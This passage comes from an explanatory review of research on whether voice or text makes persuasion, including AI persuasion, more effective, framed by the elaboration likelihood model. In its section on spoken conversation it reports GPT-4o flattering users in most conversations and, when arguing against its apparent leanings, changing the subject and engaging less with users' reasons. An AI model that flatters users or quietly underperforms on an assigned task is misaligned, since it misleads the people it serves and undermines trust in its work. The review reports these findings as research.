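The average channel effect, b2, doesn't isolate the effect of a cue, either. For the voice that hinders thought in the table, the gain with weak arguments exactly offsets the loss with strong ones, but this depends on the materials. Suppose strong arguments shifted readers by 14 points instead of 10, and a voice that hindered thought brought the shifts to +8 for strong arguments and +5 for weak ones. The average would fall from 8 to 6.5, so b2 would be −1.5 even though nobody disliked the voice. b2 also depends on how the conditions are coded. If a researcher used 0 and 1 instead of −½ and +½, with text and weak arguments as 0, b2 would be the effect of voice with weak arguments only, which in the table's example is +3 instead of 0.

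To tell a cue from a slant in people's thinking, researchers also need to compare topics that matter to people with topics that do not. A cue should have more influence when people care little about the topic, whereas a slant can appear only if they are thinking about the arguments. A voice that serves as evidence should also matter more to people who think carefully, but only when it is relevant to the proposal.

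Even a clear result for b3 would not distinguish the ELM from Kruglanski and Thompson's (1999) unimodel, because both theories allow a channel to change how people process arguments.

### Can a theory with so many roles be wrong?

If a voice can be a cue, an argument, a help, a hindrance or a source of bias, the ELM seems able to explain any result. A gain from voice could come from a pleasant cue, a loss from distraction, and no difference from two effects cancelling out. The textbook outline on A First Look criticizes the theory in general for becoming more complex and less predictive over time. It also cites the communication researchers Paul Mongeau and James Stiff, who charge that nobody can adequately test or falsify it. A later review, *The elaboration likelihood model*, says one of the model's major issues is that it is descriptive.

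Defenders of the ELM reply that a variable's role depends on the level of elaboration. It should act as a cue when elaboration is low, influence how much people think when elaboration is moderate, and bias their thoughts or serve as evidence when elaboration is high. If researchers fix the level in advance, for example by choosing a topic that will or will not affect the participants, they can no longer pick whichever role fits the results.

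The reply works well for a variable like source expertise in the 1981 exam experiment, where the researchers set personal relevance separately. Channel is harder to handle because it can itself change the level of elaboration. Suppose researchers choose an important topic to ensure careful thought, but the voice makes the message so hard to follow that people rely on cues instead. The voice has then changed the condition that was supposed to determine its role. To detect this, researchers would have to measure elaboration in each channel, not assume that an important topic had produced the same amount of thought in both.

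The model is harder to refute in the middle of the elaboration continuum. A voice can increase or reduce thinking there, depending on whether people take it as a sign that the message deserves attention, and the model has no general rule for which voices will have which effect. It also has no numerical boundary between low and moderate elaboration, so a defender could decide after a failed test that elaboration had been in the wrong range. A defender could also argue that people might have noticed a cue and corrected for its influence.

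The objection therefore holds against the general claim that the ELM explains channel effects. It is much weaker when researchers specify the channel's role, the conditions and the expected coefficient before data collection, because their prediction can then fail. One failure might show only that they gave the channel the wrong role, but repeated failures would be stronger evidence against the ELM if separate measures confirmed that people had thought as much, or as little, as the researchers intended.

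The table gives one such prediction for each role, assuming that people find the voice or face pleasant and that the experiment has enough participants to detect the effect.

| Role of the voice or face | When to expect it | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | People care little about the topic | Similar gains with strong and weak arguments (b2 positive, b3 near zero) | The gain is at least as large when people care a great deal |
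| Obstacle to thinking | Motivated people hear a complex message once, without a transcript | Strong arguments lose some of their advantage (b3 negative) | Strong arguments keep their full advantage, or a transcript does nothing to restore it |
| Reason to pay attention | The message is simple and people are unsure whether it deserves thought | Strong arguments gain a larger advantage (b3 positive) | The advantage does not grow, or grows without other signs of more thought |
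| Bias in thinking | People think hard about ambiguous arguments | Attitudes and listed thoughts both become more favourable (b2 positive) | Attitudes shift but thoughts about the arguments do not |
| Evidence | The voice or face bears on the merits of the proposal | A gain that is larger among people who think carefully (b2 positive) | The gain is just as large for a proposal on which the voice or face has no bearing |

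## Did the channel matter when humans did the persuading?

Decades of experiments with human speakers have not found one channel that persuades best. Stiff and Mongeau (2016) conclude in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* that none of live speech, video, audio, print or online messages has an overall advantage. Channel matters mainly in combination with other factors, such as how hard the message is to follow and what people think of the speaker.

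Psychologists once expected a fixed ranking, with live speech the most persuasive, then recordings, then print. Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, reviewed the studies behind this ranking and found the evidence weak. In 1934, for instance, Wilke gave students speeches on war, birth control and other topics in person, over a loudspeaker or on paper. The average shifts in opinion followed the expected order, but none was statistically reliable.

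The older studies agreed more on comprehension. People generally understood written material better than spoken material, especially when it was difficult. Yet some of the same studies found speech at least as persuasive. In Haugh's 1952 study, students learned more about minority groups by reading but changed their opinions more after listening, though the difference in opinion change was only borderline significant. To explain this pattern, the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people must accept what they hear more readily, enough to offset understanding less of it.

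### When the message is hard to follow

Chaiken tested this idea by varying both the channel and the difficulty of the message. She ran the experiment for her master's thesis, supervised by Alice Eagly, and the two published an article with the same design in 1976. The figures here are from the thesis.

Students at the University of Massachusetts were told that they were evaluating a law school's training programme. They read about a company that had not paid its workers a Christmas bonus, then spent seven minutes hearing, watching or reading a law student's case that it owed them nothing. The case had an easy and a difficult version. Both made the same three arguments, but the difficult one averaged about 30 words a sentence instead of 20 and used rarer words, such as "accretion" instead of "increase" when discussing wages.

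The analysis covered 252 students, plus a control group of 47 who read only the background. The table shows how much more each group favored the company's position than the control group did, on average, on a 15-point scale.

| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult version | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

The interaction between channel and difficulty was significant (p < .001), but some of the differences between individual groups were not. Chaiken compared pairs of groups at a strict 1% threshold. Text's lead over audio for the difficult version was significant at that level, but video's lead over text for the easy version was not. Audio and video did not differ significantly with either version.

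This pattern fits the prediction that speech can hinder thinking. Students understood the easy version about equally well in every channel, but understood the difficult one better when they read it. Readers also reported being less distracted than listeners or viewers.

Understanding was only part of the explanation, though. Students found the difficult version less pleasant to hear or watch, and those who enjoyed the experience more also agreed more. Among listeners and viewers, the difficult version was still significantly less persuasive after Chaiken adjusted for how much they remembered. The difference disappeared only after Chaiken also adjusted for pleasantness. Under the ELM, irritation with a speech could act as a cue, so the difficult spoken message may have been less persuasive both because it was harder to understand and because it was unpleasant.

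A loss of ability also doesn't explain why difficult text did better than easy text. Readers may have taken the legalistic prose as a sign of expertise. They tended to rate the law student as more expert when the language was difficult, while listeners and viewers tended to do the opposite, but this interaction was weak.

The result also fits McGuire's older theory, which Chaiken used to design the experiment. In that theory, a message has to be taken in and then accepted:

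P(persuasion) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Suppose a listener has a 50% chance of accepting any message they take in. If a difficult recording lowers the chance of taking in the message from 80% to 50%, the chance of persuasion falls from 40% to 25%. As long as the chance of acceptance stays the same, this loss occurs whether the arguments are good or bad. The ELM instead predicts that weak arguments should become more persuasive when people cannot follow them, because they will miss the flaws. Chaiken used only one set of arguments, so the experiment could not distinguish between the theories. The number of counterarguments students wrote did not differ by channel, so there is no sign that speech made them less critical.

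### When people like or distrust the speaker

In 1983 Chaiken and Eagly varied both the channel and how likable the speaker was. According to Stiff and Mongeau's summary, a likable speaker was most persuasive on video, while an unlikable one was more persuasive in audio or text than on video. Chaiken and Eagly had expected this, because video makes the speaker's characteristics more noticeable.

Trust in the speaker seems to work similarly. In 1978 Andreoli and Worchel presented a political message by television, radio or text, and attributed it to a newscaster, a former representative, a serving representative or a candidate for office. People trusted the newscaster and the former representative most and the candidate least. Television was the most persuasive medium for the two most trusted speakers and the least persuasive for the candidate. Averaged over all four speakers, the medium made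 no significant difference. An experimenter who tested only one kind of speaker could have concluded that television helps or that it hurts, depending on the speaker.

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model explains these results much as the ELM does. In that model, people who are not analysing the arguments fall back on simple rules, such as agreeing with people they like. But neither the 1978 nor the 1983 result shows that people were using a cue. Liking a speaker could also have biased their thinking, and a newscaster's reputation could be a sensible reason to believe factual claims.

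Speech does not make every fact about a speaker more influential. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, a University of Maryland thesis, female students read a description of a source and then received that source's mobile phone advertisement on tape or in writing. The source's likability mattered more on tape, while its expertise mattered more in writing. Perhaps a voice makes people think of a speaker's warmth more readily than their credentials. If so, anyone predicting the effect of voice has to specify which cue it strengthens.

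A cue can also be obvious without persuading people much. In Chaiken's bonus experiment, an actor delivered the speech either confidently or hesitantly. Students noticed the difference and rated the confident speaker as more expert. Yet in audio and video, the confident delivery moved opinion by only about 0.6 points more, which was not statistically significant. The students had no personal stake in the bonus, so the ELM might predict a larger effect. But the experimenter had asked them to act rather like jurors, which may have made them attend to the arguments. The groups were also too small to rule out an effect of a full point.

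### Experiments that varied the arguments

None of these experiments varied argument quality, so they cannot show whether a channel changed how closely people examined the arguments. In a 1993 study, Steve Booth-Butterfield and Christine Gutowski gave 243 college students strong or weak arguments from a source with high or low credibility, in print, audio or video. The topic was moderately relevant to the students, and the ELM expects features of the source to influence how much people think when a topic is moderately relevant.

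In print, strong arguments changed attitudes more than weak ones did, and the students' listed thoughts showed the same difference. In audio and video, the effect of argument quality depended on the source's credibility. Booth-Butterfield and Gutowski concluded that credibility had served partly as a cue and had partly influenced how much people thought about the arguments. Listeners and viewers could still weigh the arguments, but whether they did seems to have depended on the speaker's credibility. This conflicts with the simpler view that speech and video just make people rely on the speaker.

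The result fits the ELM, which allows credibility to play both roles, but the evidence is weak. The study had 12 conditions with about 20 students in each, and the experimenters assigned whole classes, not individual students, to conditions. Any difference between two classes could therefore look like an effect of the channel. Showing that the channels differ also requires a test of the three-way interaction between channel, credibility and argument quality, not just different patterns in print and audio. With about 20 students per condition, the study could detect that interaction only if it were very large.

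Suzanne Pallak's 1983 experiment offers a simpler comparison, though it changed only a picture. Female students read strong or weak arguments alongside either a vivid colour photograph of an attractive male communicator or a poor photocopy of it. Strong arguments produced more agreement than weak ones when students saw the photocopy, but argument quality made no difference when they saw the colour photograph. In the previous section's equation, this makes b3 negative, as the ELM predicts if a more noticeable face draws attention away from the arguments. All the students read the arguments, so the difficulty of following speech cannot explain the result.

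### Believing a video and agreeing with it

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) is the largest modern comparison. Its two experiments involved 7,609 Americans and 72 video clips. The first used 48 professionally made political advertisements on issues such as healthcare and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, people watched the clip, read a transcript or received nothing. The transcripts included every spoken word and described the important visuals, so the two versions carried nearly the same information.

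For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, Wittenberg and colleagues asked people separately whether Sanders had really said this and whether they agreed that public college should be free. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video compared with text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
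| Agreement with the message, video compared with text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text compared with no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th. The advantage of video over text was therefore small, but so was the effect of the text itself. In the first experiment, video had roughly twice the effect of text. It is fair to call video's advantage minimal in absolute terms, but a campaign that wanted to get the most from a script might still care about it.

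The gap between belief and agreement makes sense if video serves as evidence. Footage of Sanders speaking is good evidence that he said something, but has little bearing on whether free college is a good policy. The ELM also predicts that evidence will matter more to people who think carefully, but video's effects were about the same for people with high and low scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone checks an intuitive answer before giving it. The effects also varied little with political knowledge. These traits are only rough measures of motivation and ability, but if video worked mainly as a cue, we would expect it to influence careful and knowledgeable people less.

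The experiments did not manipulate argument quality. Still, if video helped strong arguments and hurt weak ones, or the reverse, its advantage should have varied a lot among the 72 messages. Wittenberg and colleagues found little variation, which is modest evidence against a large interaction between channel and argument quality. The evidence would be stronger if the messages had included some plainly bad arguments, which professional advertisers and popular YouTube channels may tend to avoid. The statistical model also pulled the estimates for individual messages slightly towards the average.

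All participants in these experiments had to pass a check that they could and would watch a video with sound, and then saw their assigned message. On social media, by contrast, people can scroll past both clips and articles. Video might persuade more people there simply because more of them stop to watch. Wittenberg later investigated this idea, according to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*. In ELM terms, the channel can do little to motivate people to pay attention when an experiment requires them to view the message.

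*Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* tested a longer programme, aimed at preventing obesity, in a trial with Dutch adults. Compared with a control group, the video version lowered both body mass index and energy intake, while the text version lowered only energy intake. The researchers had expected video to help less educated people most, but it worked about equally well at every level of education. That result is hard to explain by people's ability to process text alone. Participants also rated the video version more highly, which may have kept them interested, but the trial did not test that explanation separately.

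### Does a voice make the speaker seem wiser?

People often think that those who disagree with them have not thought properly about the issue. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley tested whether hearing such a person changes that impression in *The Humanizing Voice* (2017). They filmed six people explaining their views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. The analysis included 296 online participants, who each watched one of the speeches, listened to it or read a transcript.

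Participants rated the speaker on traits such as rationality and refinement, on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 meant an average person. Those who disagreed with the speaker gave average ratings of 0.06 after reading the speech, 0.63 after hearing it and 0.82 after watching it. The difference between reading and hearing was statistically significant (p = .004). Among people who already agreed with the speaker, the channel had no such clear effect.

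This experiment does not show that hearing a voice changes people's opinions on an issue. Participants gave their opinions on the three topics before they met the speaker, and afterwards Schroeder and colleagues measured their impressions of the speaker and memory of the speech. A participant could find an opponent of abortion more reasonable than expected and still support abortion just as firmly. Finding out whether better impressions lead to persuasion would require a separate test.

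A voice can be more directly useful when people are judging the speaker. In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley found that evaluators rated job candidates as more competent and thoughtful after hearing their pitches than after reading them. Recruiters can reasonably treat how a candidate talks as evidence of what the candidate would be like to work with.

Variation in pitch and pace may be part of the explanation. A fourth experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggested that intonation and pauses help make speakers seem more human, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*. But in Chaiken's experiment, students rated the law student as more expert when they read the case than when they heard or watched it, perhaps because the difficult version sounded bad aloud. An AI that reads out prose written for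 the page might have the same problem.

### From fixed messages to conversation

The evidence supports some of the previous section's predictions better than others. The prediction about obstacles has the clearest support, since difficult material was much less persuasive when people heard it once at a fixed speed. The evidence on likability and trust also fits the idea that speech or video can strengthen a cue, although no experiment here ruled out biased thinking as the explanation. The idea that a channel gives people a reason to pay attention has hardly been tested fairly, because most experimenters required it. Only the small experiments by Booth-Butterfield and Gutowski and by Pallak tested the ELM's most distinctive claim, that the channel or the prominence of the speaker changes how much argument quality matters.

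All of these experiments used fixed messages. The students who heard about the Christmas bonus could not ask the speaker to repeat a sentence or explain a word, but someone talking to an AI can. Speech should therefore interfere less with thinking, provided that people notice when they are confused and ask. An AI could also simplify its language after a puzzled reply. However, if it answers every question with several more claims, listeners may have even less chance to check them than they would with a recording.

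The effects of likability and trust may not average out for AI as they did for human speakers. Andreoli and Worchel included a candidate whom people distrusted, while a company will normally choose a voice that its customers like. A chatbot's spoken version could therefore outperform its text version more often than the human experiments would suggest, at least among people who do not already distrust AI.

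Video's advantage in making events believable should carry over to AI least, because a clip of a senator records something that happened, while an avatar explaining a tax policy records only the AI's own words. The effect of voice on how thoughtful a speaker seems is harder to predict. In earlier work that Schroeder and colleagues describe, people who heard an actor read a text were more likely to think a human had written it than people who read it themselves, even when a computer had produced it. A voice may make an AI seem to have a mind, but that experiment used human actors, and people who know they are talking to a machine may discount the impression.

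Wittenberg and colleagues could also match a video with its transcript word for word. This is much harder in a conversation, because the channel can change what people talk about, as it did in *Future You*. Stiff and Mongeau doubted whether traditional theories would be enough once audiences could help shape a message, but left the question open.

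## Is an AI more persuasive when it speaks than when it writes?

Nobody has yet shown that an AI is generally more persuasive by voice than by text, or the reverse. Three experiments compare the two directly. One found that people were more willing to follow recommendations given in text than by a smart speaker, another found no overall difference, and the third found an advantage for a voice with specially adjusted intonation. All three tested assistants that recommended a product, and none varied argument quality.

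Most experiments with newer models use only one channel. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes comparisons of voice and text as sparse, even though consumers can now use GPT-Live, a recently released OpenAI voice system that can listen while it talks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) does not settle the question, because it includes only seven studies and does not list channel among the features it uses to compare them, which include the model, the topic and the length of the exchange.

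### Product recommendations by text and voice

In *How social cues in virtual assistants influence concerns and persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo (2020) asked 180 people to imagine having eight friends over for dinner and asking a virtual assistant which chocolate to buy for a dessert. The assistant recommended a made-up brand. Some participants read the recommendation on a picture of a phone screen, while others heard it in a synthetic female voice and saw a picture of either a phone or a smart speaker. Participants didn't converse with the assistant, which made it easy to keep the message the same across groups.

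Voorveld and Araujo expected voice to be more persuasive than text. They reasoned that speech is a more intuitive way to communicate, so people would think less deeply and rely on quick, mostly favourable judgements. The table shows average answers on 7-point scales.

| | Text on a phone | Voice from a phone | Voice from a smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to follow the recommendation | 4.63 | 4.47 | 3.97 |
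| Recognition that it was an attempt to persuade | 5.57 | 5.08 | 5.35 |
| Worry about security | 4.66 | 4.37 | 5.14 |

People were significantly less willing to follow the recommendation when it came from the smart speaker than when it came as text, and no other difference in willingness was significant. The phone's voice did about as well as its text, so the smart speaker itself may have put people off, perhaps because they worried about a microphone in their home. Attitudes towards the brand did not differ significantly by channel (p = 0.52).

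People have little at stake when they choose chocolate for an imaginary dinner, so a pleasant voice should help if it acts as a cue. This voice did not help, but another cue, the assistant's name, did. The half of participants whose assistant was called Charlie rated the brand at 4.44, compared with 4.11 among those whose assistant had no name. If speech had hindered thinking, the name should have helped more in the spoken versions. Voorveld and Araujo found no significant interaction of this kind, but each of their six groups had only about 30 people.

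In a later preregistered online experiment with 450 participants, people could talk to the assistant. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) compared a text assistant, a voice assistant, and a voice assistant that also displayed the conversation as text. The researchers expected a voice to make the assistant seem more human and take up more of people's mental capacity, and they thought both effects would make people less alert to persuasion.

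Contrary to this account, people found the text assistant more human-like than either voice assistant. Voice did demand more mental effort, but people who reported more effort were more alert to persuasion rather than less.

*Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, reports no overall difference between text and voice in people's attitudes towards the brand, willingness to consider buying it or recognition of the sales motive. People remembered more of the branded content after using text, but in the 1981 exam experiment, how much people remembered was a poor predictor of how much they agreed.

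The study found no overall difference between text and voice, which rules out a large advantage for either channel but not a small one. If the three groups were equal in size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between text and the two voice assistants combined. It would usually have missed a difference as small as video's advantage over text in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, which was only about 0.1 standard deviations.

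### Does a voice make an AI seem more human?

Many researchers expected a voice to make an AI more persuasive because speech is a human trait. *The Effects of Modality, Device, and Task Differences on Perceived Human Likeness* (2019), an earlier experiment, supported this idea. According to Voorveld and Araujo's summary, people doing practical tasks liked a voice assistant more than a text one because it seemed more human. But liking an assistant is not the same as being persuaded by it. The assistant also seemed more human on a laptop than on a phone, so voice was not the only influence.

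Ischen suggests that a voice can instead make it more obvious that the speaker is a machine. This is plausible because listeners can recognize a synthetic voice within a few words, while a typed sentence looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

In Ischen's data, people who found the assistant more human-like also liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy it. Researchers use such patterns to estimate an indirect effect by multiplying two numbers. If voice lowers human-likeness by half a point, and each point of human-likeness goes with a brand attitude 0.2 points higher, the indirect effect of voice is −0.1. Random assignment supports a causal reading of only the first number. The second is a correlation, and people who already liked the brand may have rated everything about the assistant more generously.

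In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) tested whether better speech changes the result. The 212 participants interacted with an assistant that recommended a camera by text, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice whose intonation depended on what the user already knew. Speakers normally stress what is new to the listener. A person answering a request for a waterproof camera would probably say "it's waterproof, and it has a *ten-times zoom*", stressing the zoom. Synthetic voices that don't adjust stress in this way can sound odd even when every word is clear.

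The voice with fitted intonation produced a more favourable attitude towards the brand than text did. People also found it more human-like and felt that the recommendation was more personal, and Voorveld and colleagues attribute the gain to those two impressions. Their explanation is that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before people hear it as human, which would reconcile their result with Ischen's. In both studies the more human-like assistant was associated with more favourable ratings, but that was the text assistant in Ischen's study and the voice assistant in Voorveld's.

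The fitted voice's advantage over text could come from its intonation or simply from its being a voice, so only a comparison with the standard voice can isolate the effect of intonation. The ELM would still allow several explanations for that effect. A natural voice might be a pleasant cue, stress in the right places might make the recommendation easier to follow, or a feeling that the message is personal might give people a reason to think about it. Vaughan-Johnston's research on falling pitch shows that intonation can increase the advantage of strong arguments, but there was only one recommendation for the camera, so we cannot tell whether that happened here.

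*How to Communicate With AI Agents*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, reports that people prefer to share information with a human agent by voice but with an AI agent by text, because they regard text as the more authentic channel for a machine. The research concerns what people are willing to disclose rather than what persuades them, but it gives a reason to doubt that a more human voice will always be an advantage.

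### Does listening to an AI take more effort?

The people in Ischen's study who reported more effort were more likely to notice that the assistant was selling something. If the effort had left them less able to think about the message, they should have been less likely to notice. So Ischen's finding about effort doesn't clearly support the ELM's prediction that speech can get in the way of thinking, even though Ischen, like Robert and Dennis, points out that users can go back over text.

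One possible resolution is to distinguish two kinds of effort. A person may work hard to make out what a voice is saying, which leaves less capacity for judging the arguments, or they may work hard at judging the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo count only the second as elaboration. Ischen describes the result as users investing more cognitive effort in a spoken exchange. Voice may therefore have increased elaboration, because people who invest more effort might well think more about why an assistant is recommending a particular brand.

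Varying argument quality would help decide between these explanations. If listeners put the effort into making out the words, strong arguments should have a smaller advantage over weak ones in voice than in text; if they put it into judging the content, the advantage should be larger. Ischen's experiment cannot show which happened, and the indirect effects were small.

The channel made no overall difference to brand attitudes, although voice had two effects that should have made them less favourable. Voice made the assistant seem less human, which went with less favourable attitudes. It also took more effort, which went with greater alertness to persuasion and, through that, less favourable attitudes. Either these effects were too weak to matter or voice had some other benefit that offset them, though the experiment did not identify one.

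There was no overall difference in persuasion between voice and text, so the added transcript had no difference to remove and was not a useful test of the ELM. Even with the transcript, the voice assistant seemed less human than the text one.

These findings apply only partly to current models. Both conversational experiments used scripted assistants, which make it easier to match content across channels but cannot answer an unexpected objection or develop an argument over ten minutes. A product recommendation also gives people little to scrutinize. The finding about human-likeness is probably the more dated of the two, because it depends on how good the synthetic voice is. The finding about effort may last longer, since people cannot reread speech, however good the voice is. But it will not hold for every task, because speaking can take less effort than typing for a simple search.

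### Why beating a control group does not compare two channels

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested a much newer model, GPT-5, in both text and audio. Participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side over four turns, and participants rated the statement again after each turn and at the end. A control group rated a similar statement but talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

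GPT-5 shifted beliefs significantly more than the control conversations did, both in text (32 people, p < 0.001) and in audio (24 people, p = 0.002). This is good evidence that it can persuade in both channels, but not that they are equally persuasive. The smaller p-value for text doesn't mean that text is more persuasive, because a p-value depends on the number of people and how much their answers vary as well as on the size of the effect.

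An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the control group does not move, text shifts people by 12 points with a margin of error of 6, and audio shifts them by 8 points with a margin of 5. Both channels clearly beat the control group. The difference between them is 4 points, and its margin of error is

√(6² + 5²) ≈ 7.8

so the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for text to a 4-point advantage for audio.

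With groups of 32 and 24 people, a direct comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations, several times larger than any channel effect in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations by comparing final opinions would take about 3,100 people.

Even with a larger sample, differences between the text and audio groups could come from who took part, because Moore and colleagues recruited some of their groups at different times. They warn readers to be careful about comparing the groups. The audio group also saw a transcript as they talked, which would have removed much of any difficulty that speech caused.

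Comparing separate studies is even less reliable. The largest shift that Frantzi and colleagues found came from a spoken AI, which moved people almost one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 10 points out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 12.9 points in typed debates. But the studies used different models and topics, and Frantzi and colleagues never told their AI to persuade anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* does not help either, because it compares the spoken model with human speakers rather than with the same model's text.

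The content in a comparison can also differ along with the channel. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) studied people who got information on controversial topics from AI-generated podcasts and from pages of search results. Those who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes significantly more. Sound is one possible reason, but a podcast is also a continuous discussion, while a results page lists links and short extracts. Having already heard one side at length may influence how a listener interprets the extracts, which is biased thinking in the ELM's terms. Giving some people the podcast's script to read would show how much the sound contributed.

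### What kind of voice?

"Voice" covers many different treatments. Researchers constructed five voices for *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), a study of manipulative synthetic speech in Mandarin. Their authoritative voice was low, steady and clearly articulated, to suggest expertise, while their urgent voice was fast, high and loud, to make people act quickly. Under the ELM, the authoritative voice seems to be a cue, and the urgent voice might also leave people less time to think. The average effect of such voices would be a poor guide to the effect of either one.

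Changing one feature at a time gives a clearer result. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study at Brigham Young University, put 4,300 people in phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers randomly gave each agent a male-sounding or female-sounding voice and used the same prompt throughout. Preece explains in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* that this comparison isn't possible with human speakers, because men and women typically differ in their rhetorical strategies as well as their voices.

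Overall, the male and female voices were equally persuasive. With about 2,150 people in each group, the experiment was probably large enough to detect a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations, so this null result is much more informative than Ischen's. But taking positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes made the female voices less persuasive, and this did not happen with the male voices.

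This is evidence against a male voice being a general cue to authority. A simple cue adds about the same amount of persuasion whatever the speaker is arguing for, but here the effect depended on the position being argued. Listeners may have thought less favourably about an argument when the speaker seemed the wrong sort of person to make it, which would be biased thinking. Or they may have used a cruder rule about who is credible on which subject, which would still be a cue.

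The same prompt also doesn't guarantee the same words. If people interrupted or challenged the female voice more, the AI would have replied differently. Any resulting difference in persuasion would still be an effect of the voice, since the experimenters assigned it at random, but the voice would have had that effect by changing the conversation.

Findings on whether similarity to the listener makes a voice more persuasive appear to conflict. Nautilus describes a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* that found voices more persuasive when they resembled the listener's own. But in a 401-person experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined*, people resisted a voice assistant's persuasion more when its personality was like theirs. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks people listen more carefully to an assistant like themselves and so notice that it is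 trying to persuade them.

The ELM can accommodate both findings. A familiar-sounding voice could be a pleasant cue when people are barely thinking about the message. When they are unsure whether to think about it, similarity could make them pay attention, which would help a strong argument but hurt a weak one. An experiment that varied similarity and argument quality independently could test this. The two studies also concern different things, since a voice can sound like the listener's without conveying a similar personality.

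Researchers also need to check that changing an AI's voice does not change what it says. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked to ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. The neutral version was told to be formal and concise and to keep the same tone whatever the user's mood, while the engaging version was told to express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. These instructions would change ChatGPT's words as well as its tone. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants in the trial talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, far longer than in most persuasion experiments. A similar trial that measured persuasion could show whether a voice's influence fades as people get used to it, but it would have to keep the instructions the same.

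### Arguments and flattery in spoken conversation

Frantzi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how a spoken AI changes opinions. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it as they would a person. The researchers instructed the AI to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or to discuss the topic with no assigned position. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views, to control for the effect of speaking about the subject.

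A second AI model labeled the techniques GPT-4o used in the transcripts, and its labels matched human readers' labels about 90% of the time on a test sample.

| AI's assigned position | Shift compared with the control group | Conversations in which the AI introduced evidence | Conversations in which the AI engaged with the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 85% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 52% |
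| None | −0.37 | 73% | 74% |

All three shifts were statistically significant. The AI was more persuasive when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and it also moved people in that direction when it had no position to argue. When it argued the opposite, it changed the subject more often and used more cautious language. In that case it engaged with the reasons of only about a quarter of the users who disagreed with it, compared with 83% when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough.

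Frantzi and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to a conflict between the instruction and the model's own leanings, but acknowledge that there may instead be fewer coherent and widely accepted arguments on one side. Either way, listeners shifted more after hearing the better-supported case, as one would expect if they were weighing the arguments. This is the closest these studies come to varying argument quality. However, the two cases also differed in their conclusion, and people may have been more willing to report a shift towards the more socially acceptable one. The study had no text group, so it cannot show whether argument quality matters more or less in voice than in text.

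The AI flattered users in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on its instructions, by reinforcing their opinion or softening its disagreement so much that they faced no real challenge. Users found these conversations more pleasant and more persuasive, but the flattery had no detectable relationship with how far their opinions moved. Users also rated the AI as about equally persuasive whatever its position, even though its actual effect differed a great deal. Asking people how persuasive they found an AI is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how their opinions change.

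Flattery appeared to have no influence, which is what the ELM predicts if flattery is a cue and people are thinking hard, as they may well have been during a ten-minute argument about a contested subject. But the evidence that flattery had no effect is weak. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of flattery, and the estimate of −0.05 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.54 to +0.44, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the whole shift in the "too far" group. The estimate also appears to use the original 0-to-10 scale. If flattery helped the AI persuade people in both directions, it would raise scores in one group and lower them in another, and these effects would partly cancel out. The experimenters also did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered most where it faced the most resistance.

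### How speaking changes the conversation

People say different things when they speak than when they type. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and a knowledgeable AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier and less polished than the typed ones and repeated more words and phrases, but they covered a wider range of ideas. Jain and Wang think speakers repeat themselves to keep track of the discussion while they explore ideas.

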